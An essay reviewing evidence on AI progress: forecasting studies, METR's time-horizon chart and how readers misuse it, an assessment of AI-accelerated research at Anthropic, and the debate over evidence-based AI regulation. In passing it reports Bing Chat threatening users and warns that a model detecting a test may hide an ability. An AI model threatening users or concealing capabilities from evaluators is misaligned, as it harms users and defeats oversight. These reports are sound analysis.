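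The 5% is an average over what the participants expected to happen, and their own forecasts keep it low. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out, if one question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. Several surprises together might move people much further, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. The study had only 22 participants, who made many of these forecasts in ten minutes or less.

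Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to see a much higher risk, and for the concerned group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably assume that if someone whose reasoning they trust has changed her mind, she has seen important new evidence. They consider deference a less likely explanation.

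The two groups were closer on what AI will eventually be able to do. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Capability tests run before 2030 can't measure most of what the groups disagree about in giving those dates.

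*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament also changed neither side's views much. Adversarial collaborations, in which scholars who disagree work together, have done somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these participants had run new studies together, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do.

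### Observations that would separate the views

Better evidence on AI research automation would still narrow the dispute about research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which overlap with CSET's list of indicators. Three observations seem especially useful for distinguishing the four models. The table shows roughly what each model implies once automation is well advanced.

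| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the computing power needed for a given score falls | Faster every year | Faster, then slower | Faster, then steady | Possibly much faster |
| What human researchers spend their time on | Hardly any research | Less and less research | The same few tasks AI can't do | New kinds of task |
| Whether people still improve on AI working alone | No | Less and less | Yes, on those few tasks | Yes, on the new tasks |

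The computing-power measure is the most direct test of whether progress is accelerating. If reaching a certain score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues consider this measurement fairly feasible, and companies can calculate some of it from existing data. Several years of faster and faster gains, with no comparable growth in staff or computing power, would be hard to reconcile with the slow view. A single good year wouldn't show an explosion, because a company may have hired more researchers or had a lucky idea.

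Companies could use time-tracking software to learn how researchers spend their time, if they can resolve the privacy concerns. This measure would best distinguish Amdahl's law from the expanding pie. Under Amdahl's law, researchers would keep returning to the same bottleneck, whereas their work would keep changing if the pie were expanding.

Chan and colleagues suggest experiments that compare AI alone, people alone, and the two together on the same research tasks, to find out whether people still contribute. These trials are expensive, and people's skills vary from one trial to the next. Companies also have reasons to keep the results to themselves. Evidence that people still add a lot would undermine the marketing of AI agents, and evidence that they add nothing may make the public worry about unemployment or loss of control.

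For capability tests, Toner and colleagues arrange research work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. How long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next would give some indication of when it will reach the top. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which matter most to the dispute because sceptics mostly expect AI to fall short there.

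Even fully automated AI research wouldn't settle how much AI changes the world outside the laboratory. That depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and on how far simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have to learn from years of use. Their view would be weaker if systems that are good at AI research could also learn farming or drug development from a few examples, and stronger if each new field required its own expensive data collection.

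The two sides could make this evidence more useful by agreeing on likelihood ratios before the results come in. A believer might predict in writing that gains in computing power will speed up within two years of AI leading half of a company's research, while a doubter might predict that they won't.

Delays in the evidence are harder to fix. Hiring and spending figures reflect how companies use AI, but they may change only after AI has taken over the work. Toner and colleagues also warn that there may be little data on the top rungs of the ladder until shortly before full automation. If an explosion happened, it could begin inside a company that was keeping its best model to itself, and outsiders might see few effects until the resulting systems were in use.

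## Do measurements help non-experts judge how important AI is?

Voters, managers and people with savings in technology shares usually see evidence about AI as a number or chart that someone else has chosen, and few of them will compare models of research automation. METR's time-horizon chart has spread more widely than most, so its reception is a good example of how a measurement can help non-experts and how it can mislead them.

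### Hours instead of points

When Epoch AI's index rises from 150 to 167, an outsider can see that something has improved but can't tell whether 17 points is a lot. Kwa and colleagues chose human working time as their unit because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world, and they wanted to describe what AI can do in terms of what people can do. Everyone has some idea of what a 30-second job or a day's work is like.

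Measuring AI models by how long their tasks take people lets readers with no training see big changes. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the best model could finish a 30-second task. By February 2026, Anthropic's latest model could do computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. Witkin, who wants people to discard the chart, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that many people first encountered the case for AI being a big deal through it.

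A familiar unit also gives opponents something specific to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls METR's chart one of the clearest ways to communicate AI's growth but argues that it is badly misleading about real work. His evidence uses the same unit. He says the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend would predict.

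In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the political commentator Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had told him that METR's chart and similar measures pointed to very powerful AI arriving soon. He could do this without knowing how language models work. But neither chart gave him a reason to prefer one set of tasks to the other, and the argument depends on that choice.

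### What people concluded from the chart

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reprinted from The New York Times, reports that by April 2026 AI researchers and Wall Street investors were obsessed with METR's chart, and AI companies were competing for longer horizons. Optimists used the chart to argue that AGI was close, while people worried about safety used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Chief executives were changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

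The chart doesn't measure jobs or danger, so none of these conclusions follows from it alone. The optimists and the worriers both infer from it that very capable AI is coming soon, but they disagree about what would happen then, which can't be determined from a chart of past test results.

Sceptics preferred another METR result, the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. Someone who had heard only about the trial would have a very different impression of AI from someone who had seen only the chart, although the two results were compatible.

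Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, used the chart more directly. Its essay *2026* calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". Using METR's doubling time of about seven months, Sequoia expects agents to work reliably by 2028 on tasks that take experts a day, by 2034 on tasks that take them a year, and by 2037 on tasks that would take them a century.

Sequoia starts from the claim that agents can now probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. That is roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon that METR had published for Claude Opus 4.5, so Sequoia seems to use "reliably" to mean succeeding more than half the time.

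The claim about century-long work is harder to defend. Sequoia's examples are cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and going through every customer support ticket ever filed. METR wouldn't count either as a long task, because people could easily divide the work among themselves. Agents may already be able to do much of this work, and success at it wouldn't show that they could complete a single project with a century's worth of steps that depend on one another.

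Readers also get different doubling times from different articles. Sequoia used seven months. The Star gives seven months for the longer trend and three to four for recent models. A later report says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time makes the horizon about 380 times as long, while a four-month one makes it about 33,000 times as long.

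### Is it how long an AI can work alone?

CodeSOTA's *Time Horizon*, a page on a benchmark site, defines a time horizon as how long an agent can work before a person has to correct it. Zero Shot Press's *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book, describes a five-hour horizon as "a workday, minus lunch".

Both readings are wrong because the hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, or fail at it within minutes. A manager therefore can't use the number to judge how long she can leave the agent running.

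METR's own wording may have encouraged the confusion. Witkin quotes a summary on its website that proposes measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", and calls this kind of phrasing misleading science communication. The phrase leaves out the 50% success rate and the people whose time METR measured. Specialists shorten the definition too. Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as the length of the longest task a model can complete, before explaining the method. The Star says agents complete the tasks "reliably", although the figure is based on a 50% success rate.

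### Can people hand over anything shorter?

A five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can take over any job of four hours or less, though that is also a natural assumption. METR's January 2026 note, written by one of the original paper's authors, rejects it, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a task would take a worker t minutes. Briefing the agent and checking its result takes her c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If she notices every failure and then does the task herself, her average time is

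c + (1 − p) × t

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves a person time on average only if briefing the agent and checking its work take less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time she would need to do the task herself. For a one-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, she has to spend under 30 minutes on briefing and checking. That is easy if a program can test the result, but much harder if she has to read a contract line by line.

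When nobody checks the work, the success rate has to be far higher than when someone does. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that an agent that succeeds 50% of the time is transformative for a researcher who keeps only the good results, but disastrous for a company whose customers receive everything. Marcus puts the threshold for commercial use without checking between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. METR similarly says in its note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

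METR can't give such readers the 99% horizon they need, because measuring it would require around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that people can hand over, either. The note gives the example of an AI that needs help half as often as before, but whose remaining failures are probably more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to sort out. To calculate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and fixing.

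### Software tasks and everything else

After METR published its paper in 2025, people on social media applied the result to tasks in general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that none of the posts he had seen considered that a graph about software might not apply to the rest of human thinking.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an example of why the time a task takes people is, alone, a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. In older results from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded at about 73% of them. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information within minutes in texts that would take most people days to read.

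Readers can make this mistake about the future even if they avoid it for the present. In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd explains well why hour-long horizons haven't led to widespread automation. Most valuable work is poorly defined and involves other people. Even getting a shelf put up means choosing a design, hiring someone, agreeing on a price and checking the result. But he then says the graph suggests this is about to change. METR's tasks up to then were self-contained and had clear instructions, so the trend in them was weak evidence about poorly defined work that involves other people.

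METR has since begun to test messier work. On 20 November 2026 it released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

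These results come from one point in time, so they don't show that models will stay weak at such work. METR's own staff also judged the designs, and other experts might have rated them higher. The results still give newcomers a much better picture than a single line does, because they show which kind of work models are quickly getting better at and which kind models don't yet do well.

### Small differences and old numbers

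METR's note warns against treating each new point on the chart as a measure of which model is ahead, as people who follow AI closely tend to do. Its author says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

Someone who sees no new point on METR's chart for three months can't conclude that progress has stopped. METR says that people shouldn't treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and some important models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no time-horizon estimate when METR last listed the missing models.

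Journalists often leave out the uncertainty. The Star reports that METR's second developer study found a probable speed-up of about 20%, but omits that the data were also compatible with no speed-up. A reader would think that METR had replaced one firm result with another.

Corrections also take time to reach people. Two weeks after METR's March 2026 correction lowered the horizon of Anthropic's February model to about 12 hours, Thompson still gave the original figure of more than 14. The difference hardly matters for his argument, since the uncertainty around either number is much larger. He himself says, more generally, that a measure loses precision as it gains popularity.

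### Who can check the numbers?

Someone who avoids all these mistakes still has to trust a great deal of work and judgement that the chart doesn't show. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so a statistician can redo the calculations. But it keeps some tasks private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on them and also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. METR's reviewers decide whether an agent solved a task properly or exploited a flaw in the scoring. Witkin notes that the human times in the original HCAST set came from only 140 people.

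A non-expert might instead ask who benefits from the result. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But its work depends on AI companies giving it free access to their models. So METR doesn't earn more by reporting longer horizons, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

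METR's staff also take extreme outcomes seriously. When The Star's reporter asked its researchers how likely it was that AI would start improving itself explosively in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. METR still published the trial that found a slowdown, which is some reassurance for a reader who suspects its researchers of looking for rapid progress. An organisation that only wanted to alarm people would have had good reason to withhold that result, which sceptics went on to use in their arguments.

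METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is a more difficult case. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that much of the increase came from AI's help.

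Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. It also says there, according to the German version in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company about to sell shares, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions each reason explains.

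Readers again drew opposite conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. He gave METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. It also reports that sceptics objected that the redactions left too little evidence, or that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

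The last objection matters a great deal because a company that buys much more computing power should expect faster progress even if AI contributes nothing to the research. METR saw relevant data that outsiders didn't. Zvi also points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the comparison includes unreleased models, which the public can't test. So a layperson who wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own development has to decide whether to trust METR.

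The press could help, but it has its own biases. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read says that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American newspapers are clearly not sceptics, and that journalists who announce the coming of AGI help companies raise money. He wants journalists to keep more distance from the industry and be precise about their terms. Measurements can make it easier to be precise. Read complains that AGI has no accepted, measurable definition. A journalist can, however, look up what a time horizon means and explain it in a sentence.

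### Has the chart encouraged investment more than caution?

Some people who work on AI safety now doubt that publishing such charts makes AI safer. METR's stated purpose is to help people make good decisions about catastrophic risks, but many of the chart's most influential readers are investors. Companies and investors profit from automation, while everyone else bears much of the risk. Evidence of rapid progress may therefore help those who want to speed AI up more than those who would want to slow it down.

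A comparison with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, strengthens the argument. Chip makers came to treat the trend as a schedule and invested enough to keep up with it, since falling behind it meant falling behind competitors. This investment helped the trend continue. METR's line could help sustain the trend it describes in the same way, even if no company trained its models on METR's tasks.

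The evidence that this has happened is weak. It consists mainly of a few prominent articles that people picked with the conclusion already in mind. Sequoia's essay shows that investors cite the chart, but Sequoia was investing in AI anyway and might have written much the same essay without it. The Star says it may be only a slight exaggeration to claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market, but that isn't a finding. The chart also came out in March 2025, so it can't have caused the models' earlier progress.

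METR's time-horizon chart has also been used to argue for caution. *AI 2027*, from a group that wants the public to take AI's dangers seriously, uses time horizons in its forecasts, and campaigners for AI safeguards have cited the chart to governments. Researchers could look for an effect on investment by comparing share prices and funding in the days after METR publishes results with other periods, especially when a result is surprisingly high or low. This method would miss a slow change in what investors regard as normal.

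Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that the chart misinformed anyone. An investor who learns from the chart that AI is improving quickly may have understood it correctly, and the objection is to what he does next.

### Do charts change what people believe?

In the best test, researchers would show METR's chart to a random half of a group, show the rest nothing or a plain description, and then ask everyone what the chart means and what they expect of AI. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and the closest studies varied something other than the measurements people saw.

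Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used news headlines, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known less about the subject changed their views more.

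That is a large change for one evening, but people who go to a talk about AI risk are not typical, and half of this audience already put the risk at 50% or more. Comparing their answers from before and after the event can't show which part of it persuaded them. It also can't show whether their estimates became more accurate, because nobody can check whether 70%, say, is a better estimate than 50%.

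People might learn more from using AI themselves than from a talk or a chart. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that experience with a chatbot such as ChatGPT was associated with how concerned people were about AI. Gender, trust in science and support for caution over unrestricted innovation were also associated with concern. But the survey can't show that using a chatbot changes anyone's mind, because people who already worry about AI may avoid chatbots, and those who like new technology may try them first.

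*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a better design for that sort of question. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a randomly assigned briefing packet, and the packets varied in whether they described AI in human terms. Researchers could use the same design with METR's chart, showing some participants the error bars and others only the line, and then test who could explain the result correctly.

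Such a study should test how people read exponential growth. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who continue a doubling series by intuition usually guess far too low. The straight line on METR's logarithmic scale is easier to continue, but it hides how much each step adds. On that scale, 16 hours is about as far from a working month as it is from an hour and a half. Nguyen and Fithian found that steps of equal size aren't always equally hard for AI, so even a reader who understands the scale may misjudge what it shows.

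The scale also affects how uncertainty looks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval extends about 15.5 hours above the estimate and three hours below it. The upper part of the error bar would be five times as long as the lower part on an ordinary axis, but it is only about one and a half times as long on METR's. Both drawings are accurate, but people may well judge differently from each how wrong the estimate could be.

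### What would outsiders need?

METR could prevent several of these misreadings with a longer caption. For Claude Opus 4.5, it might read, "This model succeeds about half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer around five hours. The true figure could be anywhere from two to twenty hours." This keeps the familiar unit and adds the success rate, the kind of work and the range. It is much less exciting than "AI can now work for five hours", and newspapers may shorten it, but readers could check claims against the full caption.

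Readers willing to spend a little more time could use a second chart. Nguyen and Fithian recommend looking at time horizons together with plots of how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. A newspaper could print a simple version that shows the tasks a model passed and failed, arranged by length. Readers would see at once that models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

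Replicating the measurements would increase trust more than better captions would. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons independently, but they used METR's tasks and human times, so they couldn't test Witkin's complaint that the times came from too few people with the wrong incentives. To test it, someone else would have to recruit and time a different group. A commenter on Witkin's article suggested that Witkin write down how he expects such a group to perform and take the prediction to METR or another research group. METR's staff found the original timing very expensive, so this might only be practical for a sample of the tasks.

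A full public replication may be impossible when the company's data is secret. But Anthropic could let a second group, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, see the same unredacted evidence and publish its own estimate of the speed-up. If that estimate were also about two, non-experts would have good reason to believe the figure without seeing the data. If it were 1.2, they would know to wait before relying on either estimate.

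## How much evidence is needed before acting?

Someone reading about AI can wait for a second estimate before making up her mind, but a government often can't, because companies keep releasing new systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI's abilities change quickly but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work or that do harm, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to dangers it could have reduced.

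More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. They trace the dilemma partly to gaps in the science. Nobody can reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release poorly predict how it will behave in use. Companies also know things officials don't, such as what data they trained a model on and what safety problems came up. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month.

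The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but evidence about dangers from future systems comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Officials who insist on proof of harm will therefore act against AI-generated media long before they act to prevent a loss of control over AI, regardless of which is the greater danger.

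### The case for evidence-based policy

The dispute intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements to argue against them.

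Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, made the academic case that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

Bommasani and a larger group have since developed this position. They accept evidence beyond experiments and harm that has already happened, pointing out that health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses forecasts based on theory. But they want evidence to be credible and specific enough to help someone choose a policy. They recommend looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology. A chatbot that gives instructions anyone can find with a search engine poses little marginal risk, even if its answer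 looks alarming.

The group mainly proposes ways to get more evidence. It wants governments to encourage companies to test models before release, with help from outsiders who disclose who paid them and whether they were free to publish bad results. It also wants companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and someone to collect reports of harm after release, as the US cybersecurity agency does for hacking. Finally, it wants legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith. Trying to get past a model's safeguards breaks most companies' terms of service, so researchers who do it risk a ban or a lawsuit.

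### Why the evidence might be biased

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that a government will neglect some risks if it demands too much evidence before acting, because the evidence it sees is not a fair sample.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind them, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the episode.

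Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can readily catch a model making an openly hateful statement about a group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to detect and often remains after training. Those who decide what to study mostly come from a few countries and have benefited from technology. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that just 2% of a sample of 100 influential machine-learning papers mentioned any negative potential of the technology. It also cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

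A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. A craft that fails on 28% of its flights still has about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that it was safe.

Most of these biases make AI look safer than it is, though companies that want to impress investors with its power can make it look more dangerous than it is. The biases are a good reason to look for better evidence, but we can't infer from them how large any particular risk is.

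### Tobacco, climate and encryption

Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence about AI resemble what defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels once said. They quote three passages that warn against acting on uncertain science, and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another is from the congressional letter against SB 1047, and the third is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change.

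Although the passages sound alike, the tobacco precedent fits AI's present harms much better than it fits a possible AI catastrophe. In 1965, the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that was already killing its customers. People had smoked for generations, and researchers could compare how often smokers and non-smokers fell ill. Nobody can make such a comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. But when Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, officials could have answered him by examining systems that employers and banks already used.

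Climate change is somewhere in between. The planet was already warming when Singer wrote, but most of the damage was still to come. The closest precedent for AI is probably the ozone layer. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote, describe how scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to look for it. But those scientists, unlike AI researchers, had a well-tested theory to work from.

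The analogy works best as a warning about secrecy. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm than they told the public, and Bommasani's group cites both industries as examples of how people can misuse a demand for evidence. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their own systems. But Hiscott points out that the AI industry differs in that some of its leaders talk about the risks themselves. She mentions the cynical explanation that they want regulators to depend on them for guidance. If that is right, they may be exaggerating the danger, which tobacco executives never did.

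Casper and colleagues chose precedents in which the danger proved real. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a precaution that governments came to regret. Fearing that criminals would use encryption, US officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it include a way in for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Neither set of cases shows how often alarms about technology turn out to be justified. Estimating that would require listing alarms without knowing how they ended.

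### When the precaution is the danger

The encryption case illustrates the opposite worry, that speculative harms will be used to justify burdensome rules or to give a few people too much power. Kapoor and Narayanan were answering Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unforeseeable dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. They reply that such rules restrict people because of harm that may never happen, and put the burden on toolmakers rather than on people who misuse the tools. Governments may also adopt the rules by emergency order, without the usual democratic checks.

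Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would delay others by at most a few months. Governments that wanted more time would have to keep adding controls. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an article on a conversation with Casper's co-author David Krueger, raises a similar fear that strict controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and let well-connected firms concentrate power.

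In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, which would hinder people planning a biological attack whether or not they used AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose that policy aim to reduce uncertainty. Officials would fund research into how criminals actually use AI, and would consider whether each AI policy makes evidence easier or harder to gather.

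Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience has weaknesses. It needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. Some measures that promote it, such as encouraging open models, could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Resilience helps least against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover, the case that most worries their opponents.

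### A precaution that costs 2

A small calculation shows which facts matter most to this dispute. Suppose a precaution costs 2, in any unit, and would fully prevent a harm that costs 100. Without the precaution, the harm has probability p. Acting pays when

p × 100 > 2

which means whenever p is above 2%. Someone can therefore think the harm very unlikely and still favour the precaution. Besides distrusting such probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor think the costs of AI policies are too uncertain for this kind of calculation. The numbers here are invented, and useful only for seeing what changes the answer.

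Precautions rarely work perfectly. If this one removes a share e of the danger, acting pays when p × e × 100 > 2.

| Share of the danger removed | Acting pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% |

A licensing rule that malicious developers ignore might belong in the bottom row. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation makes disasters more likely, e is negative for such a rule, and no probability of harm can justify it.

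So far the choice has been to act now or never. Suppose instead that people who wait will eventually learn whether the danger is real, and will then pay for the precaution only if it is. Let q be the chance that a real danger strikes before they find out. If the precaution still costs 2 and works fully,

average cost of waiting = p × (q × 100 + (1 − q) × 2)

If p is 10% and people always find out in time, waiting leads to an average loss of 0.2, compared with 2 for acting now. Waiting remains the better choice as long as q is below about 18%. If p is 50%, q has to be below about 2%.

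We can also use the formula to value evidence. When p is 10% and q is 30%, waiting leads to a loss of about 3.1, so acting now is better. If a reporting rule adds a loss of 0.1 but reduces q to 10%, the total loss from waiting falls to about 1.3, which is less than the loss from acting now or from waiting without the rule.

Waiting looks much worse if people can't undo the harm. Suppose the harm of 100 builds up at 10 a year for ten years. If people can stop it after the first year by adopting the precaution, those who wait lose 12 if the danger is real, and acting in advance is better only if p is above about 17%. If they can't stop it once it has begun, the threshold is 2% again. Some people treat extinction as infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. The threshold then falls to zero, and any precaution seems justified against any risk, however small, which Narayanan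 and Kapoor consider absurd.

Rules can be hard to undo as well. If the precaution costs 2 a year and stays in force for ten years because nobody manages to repeal it after the danger turns out to be imaginary, it costs 20 in total and the threshold rises to 20%. That is a reason to give strict rules an expiry date. It also supports the approach of preparing governments to respond to a broad range of scenarios. *Radical Optionality* argues for this because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do.

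### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules improve understanding. They propose 15 objectives, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

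This is close to what the other side wants. Bommasani's group also asks for disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as common ground between people who think AI is a normal technology and people who don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, likewise asks governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Measuring CSET's indicators of automated research would require similar disclosure.

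The two sides can also agree in advance on how to respond to evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that ideally we would prevent an AI catastrophe and so never have evidence of one. It recommends if-then commitments. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer must show that a determined user couldn't extract that advice. People who doubt that such a model will ever exist can accept the rule because, if they are right, it would require little more than regular testing. But the rule only works if the tests detect the ability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that detects it is being tested may not display the ability.

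Companies also object to process rules because of the paperwork, and because they fear that what they disclose will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people they were needed, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a convincing argument for public disclosure, but it doesn't address the companies' worry that competitors will also read the reports.

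### The laws so far

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU fully met nine of their 15 objectives and the United States met one. Since then, three US states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced AI models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
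| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |

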